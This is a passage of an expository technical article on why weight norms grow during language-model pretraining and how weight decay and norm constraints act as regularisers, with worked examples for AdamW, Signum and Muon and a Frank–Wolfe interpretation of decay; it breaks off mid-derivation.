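# Weight-norm growth in language model pretraining and norm control as a regulariser

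## What a weight norm is and what changes it during training

The weight norm of a neural network measures the overall size of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The norms of these matrices tend to grow during pretraining. Developers usually restrain this growth with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and lately also with explicit limits on the norm. Both practices improve training, but Glentis, Li and Hong (2026) write in *MuonGS* that researchers still don't fully understand why they help or how much control is enough.

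Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model processes a large body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training loss is the average, over these predictions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Validation loss is the same quantity on text the model did not train on. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

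In *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization*, Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on about 12.4 billion tokens. With AdamW, the standard optimiser, it reached a validation loss of 3.154, a perplexity of about 23.4. A variant with a longer memory of past gradients reached 3.124, or about 22.7. Comparisons between optimisers often depend on loss differences of a few hundredths, like this one. The model has 12 layers, each with five weight matrices: one that computes the queries, keys and values of the attention mechanism (which lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones), one for the attention output, and three in the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Norm control typically targets these 60 matrices.

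### Measuring the size of a matrix

The size of a matrix can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the matrix viewed as one long vector. Dividing the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries gives the root mean square (RMS), the size of a typical entry, which can be compared across matrices of different shapes.

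The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input vector. Any matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026) point out in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* that the spectral norm limits how strongly a disturbance can propagate through the network.

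Two 2-by-2 matrices show how much these measures can differ. One has 3 and −4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the other has 2.5 in every entry.

| Measure | Diagonal (3, −4) | All entries 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 5 | 5 |
| RMS of the entries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ norm (largest entry) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Spectral norm | 4 | 5 |
| Largest row sum | 4 | 5 |

The diagonal matrix stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 4, so its spectral norm is 4. The uniform matrix sends every vector onto a single line. It stretches a vector of length 1 that points equally along both axes to length 5, and it sends any vector at right angles to that one to zero. So its spectral norm is 5, larger than the diagonal matrix's, even though its largest entry is smaller. A method that limits one norm may therefore do little to another.

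The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, measures how far apart the two norms are. It is about 1.6 for the diagonal matrix and 1 for the uniform one, and the maximum is 2. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a diagnostic. When the stable rank is close to its maximum, no single direction dominates, and a limit on the Frobenius norm works much like a limit on the spectral norm.

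The table includes the last row because the term "ℓ∞ norm" has two meanings. Jiang and colleagues use it for the largest entry of a matrix, as in the definitions above. For operator norms, which measure how much a matrix can enlarge an input, it means the largest row sum of absolute values. The two meanings are easy to confuse because work on operator norms is closely related to this subject. For example, *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) bases its scaling rules for transformers on operator norms.

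### One training step

Most optimisers for language models change a weight matrix W by the same rule:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

Here U is the update, a matrix of the same shape as W that the optimiser computes from recent gradients. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The factor 1 − ηλ is the weight decay, and λ is its strength. In the runs of Graldi and colleagues, λ was 0.1 and η peaked at 0.0008, so at the peak each step removed 0.008% of every weight. At that rate, the weights would halve in about 8,700 steps without updates, and training lasted 189,000 steps.

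This form of weight decay goes back to *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017). Until then most software implemented weight decay as ℓ2 regularisation, adding a penalty proportional to the squared norm to the loss. This is equivalent to decaying the weights directly under plain gradient descent, after a rescaling of λ, but not under Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, and under ℓ2 regularisation it divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with large gradients shrink too little. Loshchilov and Hutter took the decay out of the gradient and applied it directly to the weights, which cut Adam's test error on image classification by 15% in relative terms. Their λ is not multiplied by the base learning rate, unlike λ in the rule above, so values of λ from different papers are not always comparable.

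What distinguishes the optimisers is how they build U. All three that matter here start from momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

- **AdamW** also keeps a running average of each entry's squared gradient, and divides the momentum by its square root, entry by entry. An entry with small but consistent gradients moves about as far as one with large consistent gradients.
- **Signum** keeps only the sign of each entry of the momentum. Every entry moves by exactly η, up or down.
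- **Muon**, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced, treats the momentum as a whole matrix. It keeps the directions along which the matrix stretches and sets all the nonzero stretch factors to one. In practice it reaches this approximately, through a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

If the momentum is the uniform matrix from the table, Signum turns it into a matrix of ones, with spectral norm 2, while Muon turns it into a matrix of halves, with spectral norm 1. The gap grows with matrix size. For a square matrix with 768 rows, the bounds that Jiang and colleagues give put the spectral norm of a Signum update between 28 and 768, while Muon's stays at 1. In practice, Signum's steps are not hundreds of times larger, because users tune η separately for each optimiser and usually rescale Muon's update too. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation describes a choice of such scalings.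 One, from the company Moonshot, multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side, which gives its entries an RMS of about 0.2. This is close to the 0.23 for AdamW with the common momentum setting of 0.9, calculated from the formula that Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derive for noisy gradients in *Rotational Equilibrium*. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the factor 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18, both with decoupled weight decay.

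### Why the scale of a matrix can be irrelevant

Modern language models contain many normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the RMS of its entries. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and −4 maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, −4), whose RMS is about 3.54, so RMSNorm outputs (0.85, −1.13). Doubling the matrix gives (6, −8), whose RMS is about 7.07, so RMSNorm outputs (0.85, −1.13) again, and later layers receive the same input from either matrix.

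Weights with this property are scale-invariant, meaning that for any positive number c, the loss at cW equals the loss at W. Only the direction of W, defined as W divided by its Frobenius norm, affects the loss. Kosson and colleagues build their analysis on two resulting properties of the gradient. The gradient is orthogonal to W, because lengthening W does not change the loss. It also shrinks in inverse proportion to the norm of W, because the same absolute change turns a longer matrix by a smaller angle.

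An update has a radial part, along the current weights, and a tangential part, at right angles to them. Only the tangential part turns the matrix. A tangential step of length 0.05 turns W by about 0.57 degrees if its norm is 5, and by half as much if its norm is 10. How fast a scale-invariant matrix learns therefore depends on the ratio η/‖W‖, called the effective learning rate, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. Doubling the norm while η stays fixed slows learning as much as halving η would.

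Definitions of the effective learning rate vary. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derived η/‖W‖² for plain gradient descent, where a larger norm shrinks both the gradient and its effect, and η/‖W‖ for Adam, which cancels the change in gradient size. Kosson and colleagues prefer to measure the average angle the weights turn per step. Glentis and colleagues use η/‖W‖ for Muon, and note that the relative length of a step is this ratio times the norm of the update U. Two optimisers with the same effective learning rate can therefore turn their weights at different speeds if their updates differ in size.

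### Where the invariance is only approximate

Few matrices in a real transformer are exactly scale-invariant. The clearest examples are the query and key matrices in a model with QK-norm, which normalises the query and key vectors just before the model multiplies them to get attention scores. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) shows that the loss is exactly scale-invariant in these matrices. With layer normalisation, van Laarhoven noted, the invariance holds only for the matrix as a whole, so rescaling a single row changes the output.

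For the other matrices, the main obstacle to scale invariance is the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the next normalisation acts on that sum. Doubling one layer's output matrix doubles its contribution relative to the other layers', which normalisation does not undo. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases and the unnormalised last layer as other things that break scale invariance, and calls exact invariance a "strong idealisation".

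How close the matrices are to scale-invariant depends partly on how it is measured. Graldi and colleagues computed how much the loss would respond to a small change in the norm of each of their 60 matrices. After learning-rate warmup, the response was small throughout training. They also rescaled matrices in place at 24 checkpoints, always by less than 0.1%, and the loss changed by at most 0.00025. This supports treating the matrices as scale-invariant from one step to the next, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a norm doubled.

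Some weights are not even approximately scale-invariant, and builders usually leave them out of norm control. One example is the output embedding, the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score for every token. If the model is choosing between two tokens that score 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 73%. Doubling the matrix changes the scores to 2 and 0 and makes the model more confident, raising that probability to 88%. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that AdamC, a variant of AdamW with a corrected weight decay, therefore treats every linear layer as normalised except this one. Input embeddings hold one vector per token, and Wen and colleagues leave embeddings to ordinary Adam because the length of that vector can itself carry information.

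A gain is a trainable multiplier that a normalisation layer applies to each coordinate after rescaling, to set its scale. Wen and colleagues point out that multiplying a matrix by c and dividing the gain in front of it by c leaves the function unchanged. A model with a fixed matrix norm can therefore still represent the same functions, as long as its gains are free to compensate. This argument fails if the gains are constrained too.

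### The puzzle about ℓ2 regularisation

Under scale invariance, penalising large weights does not favour simpler functions. Halving every weight leaves the function unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and the optimiser can repeat this indefinitely. The textbook argument for the penalty, that small weights make a simpler function and simpler functions generalise better to new data, therefore does not apply. Van Laarhoven concluded in 2017 that, with normalisation, the penalty has no regularising effect of this classical kind, and λ does not change which functions are optimal.

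Weight decay still helps, and van Laarhoven attributed this to its effect on the effective learning rate. Without decay, the norm can grow without bound and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. On a small image classifier, combinations of η and λ with the same predicted effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error. When van Laarhoven reset the norm to 1 after every step, λ had almost no influence, except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) contains similar evidence. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the data), and the schedule of effective learning rates accounted for nearly all of the improvement in generalisation. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes weight decay as merely a correction for the norm growth that finite steps cause.

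These experiments used image networks with batch normalisation, where invariance to weight scale holds much more closely than in a transformer. In a language model, weight decay may still have some of its classical effect through the output layer and the residual sums, so the safer conclusion is that shrinking the function cannot fully explain what weight decay does. Changing λ in a language model changes both the size of the weights and how fast they change direction, and the two effects are hard to separate.

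Three questions remain. The first is why norms grow at all, given that the gradient of a scale-invariant matrix never points outward. The second is what benefit a lower norm brings. It raises the effective learning rate, but that is not obviously good, since builders deliberately lower η towards the end of training, and a growing norm provides part of that reduction. The third is whether an explicit constraint works better than weight decay, which already tends to bring the norm to a steady level, the equilibrium norm, where growth and shrinkage cancel.

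## Why weight norms grow: drift and equilibrium

A weight matrix still grows even if its gradient never points outward, because a step at right angles to the weights always ends slightly farther from zero than it began. Each step adds very little, but pretraining takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, and without weight decay nothing reliably reverses the growth.

### One step, expanded

Without weight decay, a step takes W to W − ηU. The squared Frobenius norm after the step is

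‖W − ηU‖² = ‖W‖² − 2η⟨W, U⟩ + η²‖U‖²

where ⟨W, U⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The middle term depends on the radial part of the step. The optimiser subtracts U, so a negative inner product means that the step leans outward and the norm rises, and a positive one means that it leans inward. The last term is the squared length of the step, and it is never negative.

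For a purely tangential step the middle term is zero, and the last term alone makes the norm grow. Suppose a matrix has norm 10 and takes tangential steps of length 0.1. Each step adds 0.01 to the squared norm, so after 30,000 steps the squared norm has gone from 100 to 400 and the norm is 20. Growth slows as the norm increases, and doubling it again to 40 takes another 120,000 steps. In the long run the norm grows like √t, where t is the number of steps.

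If every step instead points straight outward, each one adds 0.1 to the norm, which grows linearly with t and reaches 3,010 after 30,000 steps. Even if the outward component is only 1% of each step's length, the norm after 30,000 steps is about 46, more than twice the tangential result.

Glentis and colleagues prove the corresponding limits for Muon with a constant learning rate. Without norm control, the norm can grow in proportion to t, but if no update has a radial part, it grows at most like √t. Their example of linear growth uses a 2-by-2 weight matrix that starts with −4 on its diagonal, and its loss is the exponential of the sum of the diagonal entries. This loss always falls as the diagonal becomes more negative, so every Muon update is the identity matrix and pushes the weights directly away from zero. With η = 0.04, the norm goes from 5.7 to about 5,660 in 100,000 steps. The growth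 is linear because the loss falls as the weights get larger. A scale-invariant loss doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so √t is the better starting point for most matrices in a transformer.

### Gradient noise as a random walk

Scale invariance makes the gradient exactly tangential. Noise makes it nearly tangential even for matrices that are not scale-invariant.

Each training step computes the gradient on a batch, a small sample of the training text. The batch gradient is the true gradient over all the data plus a sampling error that averages to zero. This error shrinks as the batch grows, and at the critical batch size it is about as large as the true gradient. Kosson and colleagues argue that practical batches are often well below that size, so most of each batch gradient is sampling error.

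This noise has no preferred direction relative to the current weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the weights, so it usually increases their norm slightly. For a matrix with a million entries, the cosine of the angle between the step and the weights is typically about 0.001. The noise is also independent between batches, so successive steps neither line up nor cancel. The weights therefore follow a random walk, whose distance from its start grows like √t.

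### What momentum adds

Each gradient of a scale-invariant matrix is perpendicular to the weights at which it was computed. Momentum applies that gradient again at later steps, after the weights have already moved along it, so the update is no longer perpendicular to the current weights. Two steps of 0.1 in the same direction, perpendicular to the original weights, move the matrix by 0.2 and add 0.04 to its squared norm, while two steps at right angles to each other add only 0.02.

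In *AdamP*, Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) calculated that adding momentum with coefficient β to gradient descent multiplies the long-run growth of the squared norm by 1 + 2β/(1 − β), which is 19 at the usual β = 0.9. The result assumes that updates are equally long with and without momentum, which they call a strong assumption. They used the analysis to motivate an optimiser that removes the radial part of each update.

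AdamW does not meet that assumption when the gradients are mostly noise. It averages past gradients, and averaging independent noise with β = 0.9 cuts the squared length of each update by the same factor of 19. The two effects cancel, so the squared norm grows by about η² per entry per step, as it would without momentum. Muon and Signum set the size of their updates after the averaging, so they keep most of the outward push. For Muon with β = 0.9, Wen and colleagues derive an upper bound of 19 on the factor. For Signum the factor is about 12, by an approximation that Kosson and colleagues derived for Lion, a similar optimiser.

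Weight norms grow more when momentum has a longer memory. In *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a second, much slower momentum to Muon in a 0.12-billion-parameter model. They applied it only along directions in which the loss is nearly flat, hoping to average out more noise there. The loss fell faster early on, but by the end of training its advantage over the baseline had shrunk to less than 0.01. The norm of a feed-forward matrix they tracked had risen well above the baseline, and they attribute the lost advantage to the lower effective learning rate. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 brought the norm back to the baseline level but made the loss worse.

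Zhu and colleagues also prove that under pure noise the slow momentum raises the expected squared norm at every step, and that the norm stays finite only if λ is above zero. Part of the rise, however, occurs simply because the slow momentum is added to the ordinary update, which makes each step longer.

### Growth of the largest entry

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so it can grow while the rest of the matrix hardly changes. Signum moves each entry by η per step, so the norm grows by at most ηt over t steps. With η = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, that limit is 10. An entry moves that far only if its momentum keeps the same sign throughout.

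If the signs are instead independent coin flips, each entry follows a random walk and typically ends about η√t from its start, which is 0.1 here. Among n entries, the largest distance is roughly √(2 ln n) times the typical one. This factor is 5.3 for a million entries, which makes the largest distance about 0.5, and it rises only to 6.1 for a hundred million. Momentum of 0.9 makes the signs persist for several steps, which by the Lion approximation increases the distances about 3.5 times and brings the largest near 1.8.

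A weak but steady signal can move an entry farther than these random walks do. If the gradient pushes one entry up in 55% of steps and down in 45%, with otherwise independent signs, the entry drifts by 0.1η per step. After 10,000 steps it reaches about 1, twice the largest value noise alone would produce. In a matrix of a million entries of size 0.1, the squared Frobenius norm is 10,000, and this entry adds only about 1 to it. The ℓ∞ norm thus depends on a few consistent entries that barely affect the Frobenius norm. The same can happen under AdamW, where an entry with a constant gradient also moves by about η per step.

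The spectral norm can also grow in either way. A Muon update without extra scaling has spectral norm 1, so it raises the spectral norm of the weights by at most η per step, and the upper bound on total growth is again proportional to t. Pure noise spreads its growth over all the singular values, so it raises the spectral norm much less than the Frobenius norm. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of independent random entries, the spectral norm is only about 63 times the typical entry, compared with 1,000 times for the Frobenius norm.

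### The equilibrium norm

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, which removes about 2ηλ‖W‖² from the squared norm. This loss increases with the norm. The growth from AdamW's updates does not, because AdamW divides out the size of the gradient. A small matrix therefore gains more than it loses, and a large one loses more than it gains. The balance lies where

η²n = 2ηλ‖W‖²

with n the number of entries. The equilibrium norm is then √(ηn/2λ), and the RMS of the entries is √(η/2λ).

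Van Laarhoven made the first calculation of this kind in 2017, for older optimisers and layers with batch normalisation. Kosson and colleagues extended it to AdamW and Lion. The result depends on how growth and decay each vary with the norm:

| Optimiser | Growth of ‖W‖² per step | Loss of ‖W‖² to decay | Equilibrium norm grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | η²/‖W‖² | ηλ‖W‖² | (η/λ)^(1/4) |
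| Adam with an ℓ2 penalty | η² | ηλ‖W‖³ | (η/λ)^(1/3) |
| AdamW | η² | ηλ‖W‖² | (η/λ)^(1/2) |

The first two rows rely on scale invariance, under which the gradient shrinks as the norm grows. In plain gradient descent the steps shrink too, so norm growth slows down by itself. Adam with an ℓ2 penalty divides the penalty by the size of the gradient, so decay gets stronger as the gradient shrinks. On a small image classifier, van Laarhoven found norms close to the predictions in the first two rows when η was high and λ low, settings that made the effective learning rate high and gave training enough time to converge.

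Wen and colleagues put AdamW and Muon into one formula under explicit assumptions. The learning rate and weight decay are constant, and training has gone on long enough for the starting point not to matter. The gradients are independent from step to step and Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance in every entry. Adam's estimate of the gradient's size is exact. The equilibrium norm is then

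R = ηU √[(1 + 2αC) / (1 − α²)], with α = 1 − ηλ

U is the typical length of an update, and C is the sum of the correlations between an update and all earlier updates, with older updates discounted slightly because weight decay has shrunk their effect. Only U and C depend on the optimiser.

For AdamW with η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and momentum 0.9, the typical update has an RMS of 0.23 per entry before multiplication by η, and C is about 9. The formula gives an equilibrium norm of 0.07 per entry, the same as √(η/2λ), because the effects of momentum on U and C cancel as described above. For a matrix of a million entries, the Frobenius norm is about 71. With the same settings and the Moonshot scaling of 0.2, Muon's equilibrium norm is at most 0.062 per entry.

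Each step changes an entry by about 0.00023, or 0.32% of its typical size, so the matrix turns by about 0.0032 radians (0.19 degrees) per step. For small ηλ, the turn is √[2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)], so it depends on the product ηλ, while the norm depends on the ratio η/λ. Wen and colleagues trained two models with the same product, the first with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the second with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. By these relations, the second model should have the same turn and twice the norm. The training loss curves nearly coincided, and the measured query and key matrices had norms about twice as large in the second model.

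The gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps in this example. If the entries start with an RMS of 0.03, the RMS grows to 0.059 after 5,000 steps and 0.069 after 15,000. At the start, each step turns the matrix by 0.0076 radians, more than twice the equilibrium rate. Without weight decay, the RMS would reach about 0.32 after 100,000 steps, and the matrix would then turn at less than a quarter of the equilibrium rate.

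The largest entry also settles. At equilibrium each entry is the sum of thousands of small, nearly independent changes, so the entries are roughly Gaussian. For a million entries, the factor of 5.3 gives a largest entry of about 0.37, which is slightly high, since the median of the largest entry is closer to 0.35. The spectral norm of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would be about 4.5. These figures assume pure noise, so a real matrix that exceeds them has probably picked up some consistent signal.

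### How well noise alone predicts real norms

*Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed et al., 2026) tested the noise model by feeding AdamW random numbers in place of gradients, with the same λ and learning-rate schedule as a real training run, and comparing the resulting norm with that of the model's output matrix. The two curves coincided under strong weight decay and were close under weak decay. So the optimiser's settings, rather than the training text, almost entirely determined this matrix's norm.

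Velikanov's team also gave some matrices a trainable multiplier, and the multipliers did not follow the random-number simulation at all. A multiplier's gradient combines the gradients of all the entries it scales, which averages out much of the noise relative to the signal.

The signal can also pull a whole matrix away from its equilibrium norm. In one variant, Velikanov and colleagues removed the multiplier from the output matrix, so that the matrix alone set the scale of the model's scores. When they chose η and λ to make the equilibrium norm very small, the scores at that norm would have been too small to predict well, so the loss kept the matrix's norm above equilibrium.

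Kosson and colleagues treat such a pull as a change in weight decay. A gradient that steadily pushes the weights outward offsets part of λ, and offsetting half of λ would raise the equilibrium norm by about 41%. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model they measured a small but consistent outward push. Each gradient also tended to point slightly against the momentum, so successive steps partly undid each other. The random-walk model doesn't include this effect, but its predictions were still reasonable. The outward push was much stronger for some weights of an image classifier without normalisation layers, where the loss keeps falling as the outputs get larger.

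Real noise is also uneven across entries and across directions. For AdamW, differences between entries matter little, because the optimiser rescales each entry separately. The predicted norm still held when Kosson and colleagues simulated entries with different noise levels. Muon acts on the whole matrix, and the correlations in its formula depend on the noise being equal in all directions. Noise concentrated in a few directions would also raise the spectral norm above the estimate for independent entries, even if the Frobenius norm stayed the same.

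The learning rate η changes during a real run, so the equilibrium norm changes with √η, and the weights follow it with a delay. Wen and colleagues saw this in a 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run, where the norms of the query, key and value matrices rose during warmup and fell as the learning rate decayed. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a documented training run, the query and key norms stopped growing after about 120 to 180 billion tokens.

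The delay gets longer as η falls. If η drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 with λ at 0.1, the equilibrium RMS falls from 0.071 to 0.022, but the time needed to approach it rises from about 5,000 steps to 50,000. Kosson and colleagues found that weights fall out of equilibrium late in training for this reason. The weights are then larger than their equilibrium size for the current learning rate, and they turn more slowly.

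## Weight decay as a hidden limit on the norm

The equilibrium norm is the value at which the weight norm settles when the gradients are mostly noise. Weight decay also limits the norm for any gradients, as long as the optimiser's updates have a bounded size. Training under this limit amounts to minimising the loss over a restricted set of weights.

### Why the norm cannot stay above 1/λ

Suppose that no update U is larger than 1 in some norm. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds at most η to their norm. At a norm of 1/λ, the shrinkage removes exactly η, so even an update that points straight outward cannot raise the norm further. In general,

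‖W after the step‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W before the step‖ − 1/λ)

If the norm of each update, before scaling by the learning rate η, is at most b, the ceiling on the weight norm is b/λ, which is 10 for b = 1 and λ = 0.1. With η = 0.001, a matrix that starts above this ceiling has its excess shrink by at least a factor of *e* every 10,000 steps. A matrix that starts below the ceiling never crosses it. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove this in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* for any norm and any sequence of updates, noisy or not, provided ηλ is at most 1.

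The ceiling applies to the ℓ∞ norm for Signum and the spectral norm for Muon, because each optimiser's updates have size 1 in that norm. The Moonshot scaling raises Muon's ceiling because it enlarges the update but not the decay. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and λ = 0.1, the ceiling rises from 10 to about 63.

The set of matrices that Signum allows is a box. It contains the set that unscaled Muon allows at the same λ, because no entry of a matrix can be larger in absolute value than the matrix's spectral norm. *LionMuon* (2026) uses this containment in an optimiser that alternates between the two kinds of step. A matrix in the box can still be far above Muon's ceiling. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 10 in every entry lies within the box, but its spectral norm is 10,000.

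### The Frank–Wolfe method

The ceiling keeps the weights inside a set, but this alone does not mean that training finds a good point there. That link comes from Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe's 1956 method for minimising a function over a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The ball of radius r, which is the set of all matrices with norm at most r, is convex for every norm.

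At each step, Frank–Wolfe computes the gradient and treats the loss as a tilted plane with that slope. It finds the point V of the ball where the plane is lowest, and moves the weights a fraction γ of the way there:

W ← (1 − γ)W + γV

The new point is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so it is also in the ball. For the box, V is a corner, with each entry equal to r or −r and opposite in sign to its gradient. For the spectral ball, all singular values of V equal r.

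The training step with weight decay has the same form:

(1 − ηλ)W − ηU = (1 − ηλ)W + ηλ(−U/λ)

Here γ is ηλ, and V is −U/λ. For Signum with λ = 0.1, every entry of V is 10 or −10, and with η = 0.001 each step moves the weights one ten-thousandth of the way towards V. An entry of 0.07 with a positive gradient becomes 0.9999 × 0.07 + 0.0001 × (−10), which is 0.068993. The ordinary rule gives the same number, since it shrinks 0.07 to 0.069993 and subtracts 0.001.

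Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that the two methods take identical steps when the weights start inside the ball and the update uses the exact gradient. Real optimisers use a running average of noisy gradients, which makes them stochastic versions of Frank–Wolfe.

*Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) generalises the limit to any norm. Its framework includes Signum and Muon as special cases, and its optimiser, Scion, uses different norms for different layers. Without decay, the framework limits the weight norm only to the radius ρ of the norm ball times the sum of all step sizes, which keeps growing. With decay of strength μ, the limit is ρ/μ. Jiang and colleagues show that clipping the singular values of the update adds a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm to the constrained problem.

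The shape of the ball can affect how fast the loss falls. If the best weights are d numbers all close to 1, a box that extends to 1 in each coordinate contains them, and λ can be 1. A round ball would need a radius of √d, so λ could be only 1/√d. In a 100-dimensional example of this kind, Xie and Li found that steps matched to the box reduced the loss faster than steps matched to the round ball.

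### What the proofs guarantee

The target of these methods is a KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point, a point in the ball from which, to first order, no small move within the ball reduces the loss. Either the gradient there is zero, or the weights are on the boundary and the loss would fall only if they could move outside. For the box, every entry with a nonzero gradient is exactly at 1/λ or −1/λ. *Lions and Muons* (2025) measures the remaining distance by the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is how far the tilted plane drops between the current weights and V. The gap is zero exactly at KKT points. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), a KKT point would be the best point in the ball, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

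*Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first result of this kind for Lion, which updates the weights using the sign of a momentum that emphasises the newest gradient. In the limit of small steps, the weights first approach the box exponentially fast. Once they are inside, a combination of the loss and a term comparing the momentum with the weights never increases, though the loss itself may rise for a while. On an image classifier with λ = 10, all weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps, while with λ = 0 they kept growing. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) shows that the distance from a KKT point falls like 1/K^(1/4) over K steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

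AdamW is harder to analyse because a single update can exceed 1. Suppose an entry's gradient has been near zero and jumps to g. With the usual settings of 0.9 for momentum and 0.999 for the average of squared gradients, the momentum becomes 0.1g and the square root of the squared-gradient average becomes about 0.032g, so the update is about 3.2. Xie and Li therefore bound the average update over many steps. They prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the box with limit 1/λ. The theorem requires full-dataset gradients, a learning rate that never rises and whose sum is infinite, and a momentum setting no larger than the setting for squared gradients. It does not prove that AdamW converges, and *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that nobody has found a steadily decreasing quantity for AdamW like the one for Lion.

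Xie and Li also bound the largest weight entry when gradients are noisy and the learning rate is constant, without assuming convergence. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and the usual settings, the bound is 10 plus roughly 1 for each factor of *e* by which an entry's average squared gradient has changed since the start of training. A 150-fold change would raise the bound to about 15.

In tests on a two-layer transformer with λ = 1 and 2, the limit held when the two averages had equal or similar memories, and failed with the usual settings. The theory predicts this failure, because ηλ should be well below 0.001 but was at least 0.003 in these runs. In ordinary pretraining ηλ is around 0.0001, so the usual settings are less of a problem.

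For Muon, Chen, Li and Liu prove that the spectral norm of the weights converges to within 1/λ if the learning rate η stays below 1/λ and its sum over training steps is infinite. To prove convergence to a KKT point, they also assume that the weights start within this limit, the gradient changes smoothly, the sum of η² is finite, and the gradient noise shrinks towards zero. If the noise level stays fixed, the convergence bound contains a term that longer training does not remove. In their experiments on models of up to 300 million parameters, the singular values stayed below 0.5 with λ = 2 and below 0.25 with λ = 4, as the theory predicts.

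### How close weights come to the limit

These tests used λ of 1 or more, but a common value in language-model pretraining is 0.1, which allows entries of up to 10. By comparison, pure noise under AdamW gives a typical entry of 0.07 and a largest entry of about 0.4.

The Frank–Wolfe form explains the gap. After long training, the weights are a weighted average of all the past corners V, dominated by roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 here. If an entry of V flips at random between 10 and −10, the corresponding weight has a typical size of 0.07, the same as the noise equilibrium. If the entry has the same sign in 55% of steps, the weight settles around 1 in magnitude. The weight approaches 10 only if nearly every step pushes it the same way, and even then it takes 10,000 steps to get from zero to 6.3.

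Xie and Li expect large gradient noise to keep AdamW away from its limit, because AdamW divides by the total size of the gradient, including the noise. If the noise is ten times as large as the steady part of the gradient, the average update is about 0.1, and the entry settles around 1 instead of 10.

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, derives one formula that covers both noise and steady signal for Muon. If s is the RMS of the entries of an update before multiplication by η, the RMS of the weights tends towards

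(s/2λ) [a + √(a² + 2ηλ)]

where a is the cosine of the angle between the update's push and the current weights, positive when the push is outward. With a = 0 this is s√(η/2λ), the noise equilibrium for independent updates. With a = 1 it is very nearly s/λ, the RMS of a matrix with every singular value at the ceiling.

Apte measured *a* in a 932-million-parameter model trained with λ = 0.1 and the Moonshot scaling (s ≈ 0.2). As η fell, *a* approached about 0.0074, which corresponds to less than 1% of the ceiling. At the end of training the RMS was about 0.029, while a matrix with every singular value at the ceiling would have an RMS of 2.

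A matrix with a low RMS can still have a few large singular values. Apte notes that the feed-forward matrices of transformers can have spectral norms above 1/λ. The limit could therefore bind in a few directions while most of the matrix stays far below it, particularly for Muon without the Moonshot scaling.

### Whether constant decay misses the true minimum

Apte objects that training with constant decay aims at the wrong point. If the weights stop moving, the update and the decay must cancel, and the weights where this happens need not minimise the loss. The simplest example is a single weight w with loss (a/2)(w − c)², where a is now the curvature of the loss and c its minimum. Gradient descent pushes w towards c with strength a(c − w), and decay pulls it towards zero with strength λw. They balance at

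w = ac/(a + λ)

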